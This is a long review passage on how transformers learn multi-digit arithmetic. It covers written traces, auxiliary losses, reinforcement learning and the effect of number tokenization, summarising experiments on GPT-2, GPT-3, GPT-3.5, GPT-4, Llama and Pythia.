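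The stored result is a weighted average of the vectors for the two digits. This average identifies the pair but isn't their product, so later parts of the network must still multiply the digits. In the successful model, the final internal states for the even digits form a pentagon when plotted in three dimensions, and those for the odd digits form a second pentagon parallel to the first. The other model showed no obvious pattern.

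During training, the unsuccessful model quickly learned the first two digits it writes and the last one, which is the leading digit of the product and depends mostly on the size of the operands. It then learned the hundreds digit, but never the four digits from the thousands to the millions, where the shortcut through the last written digit no longer works.

Bai and colleagues then tested their explanation by adding a second training signal, called an auxiliary loss. They attached a small extra output to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict $t_k$ at each answer digit. For 47 × 36, the targets would be 42, 49, 16 and 1. The training text still contained only problems and answers, yet the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. It learned the outer digits before the middle ones.

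This is good evidence that the model had the capacity to multiply but lacked the column totals. It doesn't show that a model can learn from answers alone, because the auxiliary loss supplies a correct intermediate result for every digit. Like a trace, that loss has to be designed by someone who already knows the algorithm.

### What a model loses with the trace

A two-layer model has too few layers to compute the 46 tokens of the original trace one after another, so it must do much of the work in parallel. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues studied this in *Learning through Internalization* (2026) with simpler tasks, such as keeping a running total that resets to zero when it reaches a given number. The trace gave the total after each of up to 25 steps, and they deleted it from the left. With the number of weights fixed, wide networks learned to answer directly more often than deep ones, and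 a single layer was sometimes enough.

However, accuracy on unusual inputs fell as the trace got shorter. Tsilivis and colleagues trained on random inputs and also tested on inputs whose overall sum was skewed. Models that wrote the full trace usually handled both kinds, but many that answered directly were accurate only on the random inputs. Deng and colleagues tested multiplication only on random numbers of the trained length, so they could have missed a similar weakness.

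Researchers have proved that gradual deletion can work, but only for parity and simplified transformers. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for transformers with one layer. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves it for several layers, using a schedule that deletes a whole level of intermediate results at a time. For the parity of 64 bits, this schedule takes 6 stages instead of 63.

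### Direct training that worked

Direct training doesn't always fail. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, had already trained a transformer of GPT-2 Small's size from scratch to multiply long numbers without a trace. They put a space before each digit to get single-digit tokens, and drew the length of each operand evenly from one digit up to the maximum, so that easy problems were common. They also padded all numbers with zeros to the same length and reversed the product. For 73866 × 1001, the text without its spaces is `73866*01001#6689393700`. With 300,000 examples of up to five digits, the accuracies were:

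| Format | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed product | 28% | 2% |
| Zero padding | 73% | 59% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

With a maximum of 15 digits, the model was at least 99% accurate when multiplying numbers of up to 12 digits and 84% accurate when multiplying two 15-digit numbers. With a maximum of 20, it did poorly on the longer numbers.

Padding gives each place value a fixed position in the text, so the model doesn't have to search for the matching digits. The short numbers probably also help, because a problem like 00007 × 00300 has only one partial product that isn't zero, which lets the model learn how a single pair of digits affects the answer. Bai and colleagues trained only on four-digit numbers, in which nearly all the partial products matter at once. Their result therefore shows that direct training fails on that kind of data, but it doesn't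 show that transformers can't learn multiplication from answers alone.

The format may matter in other ways too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) revisits four-digit multiplication with small Llama-style transformers trained from scratch without step-by-step traces, and attributes their success with carries to separators.

### Whether the difficulty comes from the layout

Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependency, meaning that an answer digit depends on many distant digits in the text. Wei replied in March 2026 that this is a "mirage", defined as a difficulty that disappears when both the problem's layout and the kind of network change, provided that the new combination also needs a simpler rule and generalises better.

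Wei's example is the network with 321 weights that multiplies binary numbers on a grid. It is a cellular automaton, which updates every cell of a grid by the same rule, using only the cell and its immediate neighbours. At the start, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contains $a_i b_j$. In each step, the values outside the left-hand column move one cell down and one to the left. In the left-hand column, each cell keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the columns change as follows, with the units first:

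| Step | Left-hand column | Right-hand column |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The result is 1001 in binary, or 9. After the first step, the left-hand column contains the column sums $s_k$, and the other two steps handle the carries.

Wei taught the network this rule by taking grids at random stages of a calculation and training it to predict the next state. In use, a program applies the network repeatedly and rounds each cell to a whole number every time, which removes small errors before they build up. The number of steps is roughly the number of bits, and the 4,096-bit products took 4,106 steps. All ten training runs succeeded at this size, while a version with 81 weights succeeded in only three of ten.

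This shows that the adding and carrying in long multiplication can consist entirely of local steps, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The grid started with the partial products in place, whereas Bai and colleagues' unsuccessful model failed to bring the right pairs of digits together. The training data also gave the correct next state for every cell, which is more detailed guidance than any trace in these experiments. All of Wei's tests were in binary, where the product of two digits is only 0 or 1. Wei expects decimal multiplication to be local too, though with a more complicated encoding.

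The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In Wei's automaton, information still travels from one end of the number to the other, but over thousands of small steps. A language model that answers directly has only its layers to do this. Writing a trace would give it more steps, which is why Wei accepts that traces partly solve the problem.

### Traces in only some of the examples

In ordinary text, worked solutions are rarer than bare answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* by including a trace in only a fraction of the training examples. They trained transformers with GPT-2's architecture and tokenizer from scratch on 808,000 products, and put spaces between the digits so that each digit was a token. The operands had four, five or seven digits in both training and testing. The traces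 were like those of Deng and colleagues, but they stayed in the data throughout training.

When every example had a trace, the models quickly learned to multiply. With traces in 10% or 25% of examples, accuracy stayed near zero if the program always picked the most probable token. But when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, accuracy in some runs jumped to about the share of examples with traces. These models had learned to multiply with a trace, but they wrote one only as often as traces appeared in the training data, and otherwise guessed the answer.

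Right after the problem, the model writes either the first digit of the trace or a marker that introduces the answer. If a quarter of the training examples have traces, the marker is the more probable token, so a program that always takes the most probable token never produces a trace. This fits what Tsilivis and colleagues observed, which was a threshold at roughly one half, with unstable results around it.

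They then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own answers and rewarded answers become more probable. For each problem, the model wrote four answers and received a reward of 1 for each correct product. A direct guess at a long product is almost never right, so nearly all the rewards went to answers with a trace, and the model soon wrote traces much more often. In some runs with traces in only 10% or 25% of the examples, accuracy rose from about zero to 100%. With four-digit numbers, every share of traces had at least one stage of the earlier training from which reinforcement learning succeeded.

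Reinforcement learning made these models use a multiplication method that they had already learned but seldom chose. It failed with seven-digit numbers and traces in 10% of the examples because none of the three models had learned to multiply even with a trace, after up to 38 hours of training on a GPU. Almost no answers were correct, so there was almost nothing to reward. Starting reinforcement learning too early failed at other sizes for the same reason.

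About 80,000 of the seven-digit examples contained a trace, but each trace was about 150 tokens long, and the model had to get all of it right to earn a reward. More training or a larger share of examples with traces might have been enough. The models did learn from seven-digit numbers when every example had a trace.

Some apparent failures came from a few models that learned to give the right product but then kept writing until they reached the length limit. These models were trained on four-digit numbers, with traces in half the examples. The final test marked their answers wrong, although the reward had counted them as correct.

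The models in this study never learned to answer directly, although most of their training examples had no trace. The rest had full traces. *Learning through Internalization* reports a different result for running totals, where the training data mixed traces of every length from none to complete, and each example stated how long the response should be. Many of the models trained on this mixture, without any schedule for deleting steps, could answer directly or write out the full trace, depending on the length requested.

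## Step-by-step arithmetic in the number tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3

A trace for long addition starts with the last digit of each number. With single-digit tokens, the model can attend to that digit directly. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a tokenizer whose number tokens come straight from byte-pair encoding, so the last digit is often part of a longer token whose length varies between numbers.

### Finding a digit inside a token

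Take 3500 + 4500 = 8000. *bpe blues +* gives the splits 35|00 and 4|500, so the digits of each column are in these places:

| Column | Digit of 3500 | Digit of 4500 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | end of `00` | end of `500` | 0 |
| Tens | start of `00` | middle of `500` | 0 |
| Hundreds | end of `35` | start of `500` | 5 + 5 = 10, so 0 and carry 1 |
| Thousands | start of `35` | `4` | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 |

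Only one of the eight digits, the 4, has a token of its own.

Each token is an entry in a list of about 50,000, and the entry for `500` doesn't show that it consists of a 5 and two 0s. The model has to learn separately which digits make up each of the hundreds of number tokens. A pretrained model may already know many of these spellings, but recalling them adds work to every step that refers to a digit in the original problem.

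Traces that copy the shrinking operands are also difficult because the model can't just copy the tokens that remain after a digit is dropped. For example, 710 is one token and 711 is two, so dropping the last digit turns 7105 into one token and 7115 into two.

The usual fix is to separate the digits, as in `3 5 0 0` or `[3,5,0,0]`. If a trace begins by writing the operands this way, the model has to convert the original tokens into digits only once.

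### GPT-2 with and without spaces

Lee and colleagues tested how spaces between digits affect addition in a GPT-2 network with 85 million parameters. They trained it from scratch and fine-tuned the pretrained version, each with and without the spaces. For comparison, they trained another copy from scratch with one token per character. The network added well with character tokens and with spaced digits, and the pretrained version did better than the one trained from scratch.

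This is a fairly clean test of number tokens because adding the spaces changes neither the network nor the tokenizer. However, the spaces also give the model more forward passes, since a four-digit answer takes four instead of one or two. Lee and colleagues don't mention a trace in these runs, so the result is about learning to add in general, not learning from written steps.

### Fine-tuning GPT-3

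Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3 through OpenAI's service: Ada (the smallest), Curie and Davinci (the largest). Each run used 1,000 problems with operands of up to three digits, went through them four times, and ended with a test on 1,000 new problems. They used the same four formats as for their small models, but added spaces to the two formats without a trace:

| Format | Problem | What the model writes |
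|---|---|---|
| Plain | `6 7 7 + 8 9 8` | `1 5 7 5` |
| Reversed | `7 4 9 + 7 8 5` | `4 3 5 1` |
| Simplified trace | `32+981` | `A->3 , C->0`, then the other columns, then `1013` |
| Detailed trace | `356+787` | `[3,5,6] has 3 digits.`, then the other steps, then `1 1 4 3` |

Both traces therefore start from operands in irregular tokens, but only the detailed one goes on to separate their digits. These are the exact-match accuracies:

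| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Plain | Reversed | Simplified trace | Detailed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, addition | 2% | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Curie, addition | 0% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Ada, addition | 0% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Davinci, subtraction | 0.1% | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |
| Curie, subtraction | 0.1% | 24.1% | 6% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
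| Ada, subtraction | 0% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 81.5% |

Even Ada learned to add almost perfectly with the detailed trace. Irregular tokens in the problem are therefore not a major obstacle for a pretrained model if the trace spells out the operands first.

The small model that Lee and colleagues trained from scratch also needed only 1,000 detailed traces, but it went through them far more often. Its listed settings imply about 800 million characters of training text, compared with about 1.1 million for four passes through 1,000 traces. In this format, pretraining reduced the number of passes needed but not the number of examples.

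In the simplified trace, the model has to identify the digits inside the original tokens at every column. Davinci mostly managed this for addition problems, but Curie and Ada did not. Larger models may have learned better which digits each number token contains, or they may do more computation in one forward pass. The simplified trace also leaves out the column sums. Lee and colleagues didn't test it with spaced operands, so the gap between the two traces can't be attributed to the tokens alone.

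### When a new format did worse than the plain one

On addition, all the other formats did better than the plain one. On subtraction, Davinci and Curie did worse with reversed answers than with plain ones, and worse still with the simplified trace. Ada scored below 4% with all three formats.

Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to "unlearn" the ordinary notation it had learned in pretraining. They had seen something similar in their small models, which use single-digit tokens. A model trained on three-digit sums in one format learned four-digit sums fastest in the same format. But unlearning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 had also learned ordinary addition in pretraining, and the new formats still helped with addition.

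Davinci scored higher with the reversed format than with the plain one on addition (80.9% against 34%), but lower on subtraction (66.0% against 84.8%). Much of this change comes from the plain score, which rose by more than the reversed score fell. Plain subtraction has an advantage because the minus sign comes first, as in `- 2 9 7`, so every later digit can depend on it. In a reversed answer such as `3 3 2 -`, the sign comes too late to help with the digits.

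The low score for plain addition is harder to explain. The one training example for plain addition that Lee and colleagues print has no space after the equals sign (`=1 5 7 5`), while the subtraction example has one. In this tokenizer, a digit with a space in front is a different token from the same digit without one, so the missing space may have affected the score.

With the simplified trace, Davinci's accuracy drops from 88.7% on addition to 15.4% on subtraction. The operands have the same lengths and the same kinds of tokens in both tasks, so the difficulty of finding digits alone can't explain the drop. The last step of the subtraction trace, such as −300 + 99 = −201, can't explain it either, because the detailed trace includes the same step and Davinci scored 99.5% with it. The remaining explanation is the work on each column, where the model has to find two digits, subtract them and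 decide whether to borrow, all without writing the calculation down. Lee and colleagues don't report which of these steps went wrong.

They also didn't test GPT-2 or GPT-3 on numbers longer than those in the fine-tuning data.

### Prompting GPT-3 with a worked trace

*Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* (Akyürek and Akyürek, 2022) puts traces in the prompt instead of the training data, so it tests whether an already trained model can follow a trace, not whether a model can learn from one.

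The experiments used code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 for writing program code, and tested it on 100 pairs of numbers at each length. Each prompt contained three worked examples with numbers of up to six digits, so the tests on seven-digit numbers also measured length generalisation. For each column, starting from the right, the trace gave the digit to write and the digit to carry.

At first the trace worked no better than examples that gave only the answers. Akyürek and Akyürek suggest that the trace may have been poorly designed, or that GPT-3 may have memorised the usual way of asking such questions. They also point to the tokenizer, which doesn't split numbers into digits, so the method GPT-3 had learned for addition was probably different from the digit-by-digit one the trace required.

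They then separated the digits:

| Digits in the prompt | Examples with answers only | Examples with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Together, as usual | worked well | no better |
| Separated by commas | failed | much better than answers only, but worse than answers only with ordinary numbers |

With the digits separated, the model could no longer add without a step-by-step trace. This suggests that irregular tokens were not the main obstacle, since separating the digits should otherwise have made addition easier. The model seems to have learned addition in a particular notation, and even a small change to that notation, writing "+" instead of "plus", lowered accuracy on seven-digit numbers.

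Commas give the trace single digits to work with, but they also take away the notation that the model knows. The trace may have helped with commas because it could now refer to separate tokens, or just because the answer-only prompt had failed and left more room for improvement. The experiment doesn't show which. Unfamiliar notation is less of a handicap with fine-tuning, since the model can get used to it over 1,000 examples.

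Akyürek and Akyürek then removed parts of the trace but kept the commas. Accuracy fell when they left out the carries and the digits to write. It also fell when the model had to give the answer in the usual order without first collecting the digits in reverse.

Labelling the carry, as in `(c=1)`, also improved accuracy at every length, including seven digits. Without the label, nothing in a column sum such as 1 + 8 + 9 shows which number is the carry. Telling the model that it was "a perfect calculator" made little or no difference, and asking it to think step by step without any examples didn't work at all.

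Adding more examples to the prompt helped more with the trace than without it, though Akyürek and Akyürek advise caution about this result until someone repeats it with more data.

### Traces in unseparated GPT-2 tokens

In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained transformers on step-by-step traces using GPT-2's number tokens unchanged. The networks had six layers with about 10.6 million weights, much like the small model of Lee and colleagues, but the vectors for GPT-2's large vocabulary brought the total to 49.3 million. Kasliwal pretrained them on Wikipedia text, then trained them on traces for all four operations. For addition and subtraction, the operands ranged from 10 to 999.

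The addition trace splits numbers by place value:

`482 + 357 = 400 + 300 + 80 + 50 + 2 + 7 = 700 + 130 + 9 = 839`

The model has to break 482 into 400 + 80 + 2, which again requires it to have learned which digits a token contains, though it never has to pick out "the last digit". The subtraction trace goes through the columns from the right and names each place in words, as in "4 ones - 7 ones (borrow 10)".

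Four runs with 100,000 steps of arithmetic training all scored 100% on addition and subtraction. Each score comes from only 25 problems, so the true accuracy could be as low as about 87%. But two later runs scored about 99% on more than 500 problems per operation. So even a small network can learn to add and subtract with traces despite irregular tokens, at least for numbers of up to three digits.

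Some changes unrelated to the tokenizer had large effects. Replacing several of GPT-2's older components with newer ones, including rotary position encoding, raised addition accuracy after 5,000 steps from 8% to 56%. In another comparison, filling each training sequence with one problem and padding instead of continuous text lowered addition accuracy from 84% to 4%. When two papers use different training setups, differences like these could easily hide an effect of the tokenizer or be mistaken for one.

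Multiplication mostly failed, for a reason that Kasliwal could see in the traces. For 983 × 43, the model wrote all six partial products correctly:

`36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9`

It then had to add them in a single step and wrote 43992 instead of 42269. On a larger test of 1,000 products, the best accuracy was 11.2%. Kasliwal proposed, but didn't test, adding two terms at a time, much like the running totals that Cho and colleagues used with single-digit tokens.

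Kasliwal also tested the two later runs, each at two stages of training, on four-digit numbers between 1000 and 4999. Each of the four resulting models solved none of the 486 additions and between 0.6% and 1.9% of the 483 subtractions.

Kasliwal attributes this collapse mainly to position encoding and the lack of longer training examples, but also names the tokeniser as a possible cause. A model that has mostly added pairs of single tokens must now add numbers split irregularly into several tokens, so the test changes the tokenisation of the numbers as well as their length.

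The suspicion is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it. Kasliwal didn't train a comparison model with single-digit tokens, and each setup had only one random seed. The trace also changes at four digits, because it needs a term for the thousands, and no addition trace in the training data had one.

A comparison model might well have failed anyway, as the small models of Lee and colleagues did at four digits with single-digit tokens and a detailed trace. If both versions score zero, we learn nothing about the effect of the tokenizer. A better test would take a format that already extends to longer numbers with single-digit tokens, such as the recopied lines of Hou and colleagues, and change only the tokens.

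## Three-digit tokens read from the left in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI replaced GPT-3's irregular number tokens with left-to-right groups of three digits. In experiments that began in April 2023, Singh and Strouse measured how much accuracy the models lost because the groups start from the left. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but GPT-5 still groups digits the same way.

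### One sum in two groupings

The two groupings split 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 as follows:

| | Left-to-right | Right-to-left |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | 830\|208\|0 | 8\|302\|080 |
| Second operand | 352\|945\|6 | 3\|529\|456 |
| Answer | 118\|315\|36 | 11\|831\|536 |

With right-to-left groups, each answer token is the sum of the two operand tokens in the same position: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536.

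With left-to-right groups, the answer's tokens don't line up with the operands' tokens when the sum has an extra digit. In 8302080 + 3529456, the operands split into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6. The middle tokens add up to 1153, which leaves 153 and carries 1 to the front, where 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183. The last digits add up to 6, so the answer is 11831536, which the tokenizer splits into 118, 315 and 36. To write 315, the model has to combine the last digit of 1183 with the first two digits of 153.

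### Adding commas

OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so Singh and Strouse couldn't directly choose how digits were grouped into tokens. Instead, they wrote the numbers with commas. No token contains both digits and a comma, so 8,302,080 splits into 8, 302 and 080, with a comma token between the groups.

They used operands of seven to nine digits, which take three number tokens in either grouping. The 90 test problems included ten for each pair of lengths. Each prompt began with one, two, four or eight solved examples of the same lengths and in the same notation. The models then answered without writing any steps. With eight examples, the March 2023 versions had these accuracies:

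| Model | Left-to-right | Right-to-left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

The differences amount to 20 problems for GPT-3.5 and 13 for GPT-4. More examples helped a little with ordinary numbers. With only one example, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% on numbers without commas and 95.6% on numbers with them.

Familiarity with commas in long numbers can't explain why they help. Singh and Strouse tested this by replacing the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, as in 8#302#080. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with all of them, even though numbers with hash signs are rare in ordinary text.

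Another possibility is that the additional tokens give the model more computation. Singh and Strouse put extra spaces around the plus and equals signs of ordinary problems, which lengthened the eight-example prompt from 195 tokens to 240, close to the comma version's 247. Accuracy stayed well below the right-to-left result. But the extra spaces were all in the prompt, so they gave the model no extra forward passes while it wrote the answer.

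They therefore also tried commas that keep the left-to-right groups, as in 830,208,0 + 352,945,6. This adds as many tokens to the answer as ordinary commas do, but accuracy was often lower than with no commas at all. The unusual notation may partly explain this, since GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of an operand, apparently completing its last group. Even so, the result shows that extra passes alone aren't enough to improve accuracy.

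### Errors in the fourth digit

For a closer look at the errors, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 problems, 100 for each of thirteen combinations of operand and answer lengths. With right-to-left groups, it got only 25 wrong. With left-to-right groups, accuracy depended on the length of the answer:

| Length of the answer | Problems | Accuracy with left-to-right groups |
|---|---|---|
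| Same as at least one operand | 900 | 93.8% |
| Longer than both operands | 400 | 8.25% |

In 600 of the 900 problems in the upper row, the operands have different lengths, so their left-to-right digit groups don't line up. GPT-3.5 still solved at least nine in ten of these, so misaligned operands were not its main difficulty. It failed when the answer's tokens lined up with neither operand.

In 365 of the 400 problems with a longer answer, the model failed in the same way, getting the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, sometimes along with later digits. In 11831536, the fourth digit is the 3 of the front sum 1183. The first answer token holds only 118, so the model has to put the 3 at the start of the next token.

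GPT-3.5's choice of this digit was close to random. Singh and Strouse estimated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the second token, which measures how widely they are spread over the possible tokens. An even choice between ten options has an entropy of 2.30, and the model's was at least 2.07. The entropy was just as high on the few problems it got right. The accuracy of 8.25% is also close to the 10% expected from guessing one digit. Singh and Strouse suggest that the model got the last two digits of the token right and guessed the first.

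The number of carries in a problem had no clear effect on accuracy, apart from the final carry that lengthens the answer. In nearly all the remaining errors, with both groupings, the last digit of an answer token was off by 1. A carry from the next token changes that digit, so the model had probably missed a carry or added one that wasn't there. With right-to-left groups, 24 of the 25 errors were of this kind.

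### Restating the problem before solving it

GPT-3.5 could also do the regrouping itself. Singh and Strouse gave it problems without commas and examples in which the answer begins by repeating the problem with commas. For 8302080 + 3529456, the model then writes

`8,302,080+3,529,456=11,831,536`

With enough examples, accuracy was nearly as high as when the original problem had commas. The improvement was smaller when the examples had commas only in the answer. The model therefore needs right-to-left groups in the operands as well as the answer.

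The restated problem is a very short trace with no arithmetic. It helps because the model can base its answer on 8|302|080 instead of 830|208|0. To write it, the model must have learned which digits each token contains, and GPT-3.5 evidently had. Singh and Strouse conclude that models can convert between the groupings in writing but don't do so inside a forward pass. The detailed trace that Lee and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-3 starts similarly, by listing the digits of both operands. Part of the benefit of such a trace may come from this copying rather than from the sums and carries that follow. Singh and Strouse didn't test a trace with carries or train any models.

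### Counting letters inside tokens

Copying the problem into better tokens works only if the model copies it correctly. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, studied a task where this often seems to fail. They asked GPT-4o mini to count one letter in random strings of a's and b's, either directly or by going through the string and updating a counter. They wrote each string in four formats and tested 1,000 strings per length range. These are the accuracies for counting the letter a:

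| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, with steps | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `abba` | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| `a b b a` | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| `a, b, b, a` | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| `"a", "b", "b", "a"` | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

In the unseparated format, a token usually contains several letters. Spaces and commas separate the letters, but a letter may still share a token with the separator. Only the quotation marks give each letter its own token.

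The written steps raised accuracy on the longest strings from 7.9% to 56.1% with quotation marks, but lowered it from 6.4% to 2.0% without separators. Every wrong count of a's on the longest unseparated strings was too low, as would happen if the model overlooked letters inside tokens.

One of the printed answers shows this kind of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went through an unseparated string letter by letter and added 1 to its count for each "a" it listed. It counted 14, but the string contained 17. Each addition was correct, so the model must have listed the wrong letters.

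On the longest strings, Claude's accuracy for the letter a was 50.6% without separators, 91.4% with commas and 87.3% with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the quotation marks made the written steps too long. Separators may also help a model keep its place in a long run of a's and b's, regardless of how the string is tokenised. The experiment didn't include a test like Singh and Strouse's misplaced commas, such as a separator after every third letter, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from tokenisation.

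The researchers explain the results with "token awareness", meaning that the model's internal vector for a token includes a given property, such as the number of a's. They infer from the model's wrong counts that it lacks this awareness, but they don't test which letters it associates with individual tokens.

### Can a trace express more than its tokens?

A follow-up by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, turns this into a general argument about traces. A trace carries a calculation forward only if the model can write its intermediate state as text and recover it on the next pass. If the vocabulary can't express some of these states, the calculation loses information. The paper writes this limit as

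$$\text{fidelity of the trace} \le \frac{|\phi(S_h) \cap S_o|}{|S_h|}$$

Here $S_h$ is the set of the model's internal states, $\phi$ turns a state into text, and $S_o$ is the set of texts that the vocabulary can express. The right-hand side is roughly the share of states that the model can express as text. Zhang and colleagues don't calculate this share for any model or tokenizer.

The limit matters little for long addition, because a vocabulary of one- to three-digit tokens includes all ten single digits, so a model can write any digit or carry separately. It can also change the grouping partway through, as GPT-3.5 did when it restated the problem with commas. The argument about hidden information is stronger, since a trace will go wrong if the model hasn't learned which digits its tokens contain.

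The experiments in the 2025 paper cover counting, sorting and reversing, but not addition or multiplication. Its main counting figures for GPT-4o mini are the same as those from 2024. Of the three tasks, sorting digits is the closest to arithmetic. With written steps, GPT-4o mini correctly sorted 56.2% of strings of 5 to 10 digits, and 84.4% when the digits were given as a list of separate items. For 15 to 20 digits, accuracy fell to 0.8% for strings and 4.8% for lists. Separating the digits helped, but something else limited the model on longer inputs.

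The paper also reports that GPT-4o mini outperformed o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but this comparison uses different input formats. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, o1 scored 50% without separators, while GPT-4o mini scored about 70% when counting b's with quotation marks around the letters. Without separators, GPT-4o mini scored under 3%, even with written steps. The researchers conclude that better reasoning methods don't make up for a poor tokenizer, but o1 did far better than GPT-4o mini when neither had separators.

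### Whether the gap persists in newer models

Singh and Strouse repeated their addition test on later OpenAI models. The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 did as badly without commas as the March version. In GPT-4, the gap in accuracy with and without commas shrank considerably from March to June, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the left-to-right grouping of digits and that Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published the sizes.

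With an open model, researchers can change the tokenizer directly instead of using commas. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was trained on digits grouped from the left, and added a rule that groups them from the right. It left the model's weights unchanged. Average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%, but subtraction, multiplication and division showed no significant difference. Splitting numbers into single digits worked much worse, and accuracy fell quickly after the first few digits.

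The advantage of right-to-left groups depended on the length of the operands. If the length is a multiple of three, the operands have the same tokens in either grouping, and only the answer can differ. For example, the answer to 999 + 111 is 111|0 when grouped from the left and 1|110 when grouped from the right. By Singh and Strouse's explanation, left-to-right groups should do worse here because the answer is longer than both operands, but Llama 3 did slightly better with them in such cases. Right-to-left groups were ahead at the other lengths, where the operands have different tokens too. In this model, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from regrouping the operands.

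In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a larger improvement with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Grouping the digits in the problem from the right raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Ten is not a multiple of three, so every operand had different tokens in the two groupings, whereas Hugging Face's average included lengths where the operands' tokens didn't change. Zheng and colleagues don't report addition and subtraction separately, so it isn't clear whether subtraction improved as well.

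The evidence for newer closed models is indirect. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, particularly on longer numbers, so the tokenizer still affects its arithmetic.

This is probably not the effect that Singh and Strouse found. When digits are grouped from the left, the tokens of two numbers of equal length line up with those of their sum unless a final carry makes the sum one digit longer. This is true whether the numbers have 30 digits or 31, so the misalignment can't explain why numbers are easier when their length is a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues point to the shorter token at the end of other numbers. Grouping from the right would only move that token to the front, and they didn't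 test whether this would help.

Many of the errors came from adding the wrong digits together, as if one operand had shifted sideways. The most common shift was three places in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and one place in Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which use single-digit tokens. In both cases, that is the length of one token. The models with single-digit tokens tended to make more of these errors, so longer tokens may help a model track digit positions in a long number.

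Repeating the comma test on current models would need care, because the notation itself may affect their accuracy. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on 336 calculations in various scripts and number formats, and found that accuracy drops in the less common ones. GPT-4o's tokenizer produces the same groups of digits for 922,436.38 and 922'436,38, so grouping could not explain a difference in accuracy between these two formats.

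## Training the same model with different number tokens

Tests that add commas or regroup digits leave a model's training unchanged. They show how well the model copes with other tokens, not which tokens it would have learned best from. Comparing finished models doesn't answer that question either. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, provide an example in an appendix. (They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who labelled digits with letters.) They gave multiplication problems to one model with single-digit tokens and one with multi-digit tokens:

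| Problem | Multi-digit tokens | Single-digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 digits, bare problem | 79.0% | 30.7% |
| 10 × 2 digits, bare problem | 23.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 × 3 digits, in a word problem | 8.1% | 22.4% |

The appendix concludes that single-digit tokens are consistently better, but its figures show the opposite for bare problems with two three-digit numbers. The appendix doesn't describe how else the models differ, so we can't attribute either result to the tokens.

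### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison of number tokens uses the same network and the same problems, and changes only the tokens. The experimenter also has to choose whether the models train on the same number of sums or the same number of tokens. With single-digit tokens, `4867+5386=10253` has 15 tokens, and with three-digit tokens it has 8. Training on equal numbers of sums favours the single-digit model, which processes nearly twice as many tokens and gets five corrections per answer instead of two. Training on equal numbers of tokens favours the three-digit model, which sees nearly twice as many sums. A result is most convincing if it holds under both conditions.

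Left-to-right grouping misaligns columns as well as making tokens larger, so comparing it with single-digit tokens would mix the two effects. Both versions should use the same position encoding, and the learning rate should suit both. The length of the test numbers should be stated in tokens as well as digits.

### Pythia in base 10, 100 and 1000

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They bypassed the tokenizer and gave the network one of three sets of number tokens: 10 single digits, 100 pairs or 1,000 groups of three. They grouped digits from the right, which avoids the misalignment that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5. For example, 4867 became 4|8|6|7, 48|67 or 4|867, which is equivalent to writing it in base 10, 100 or 1,000.

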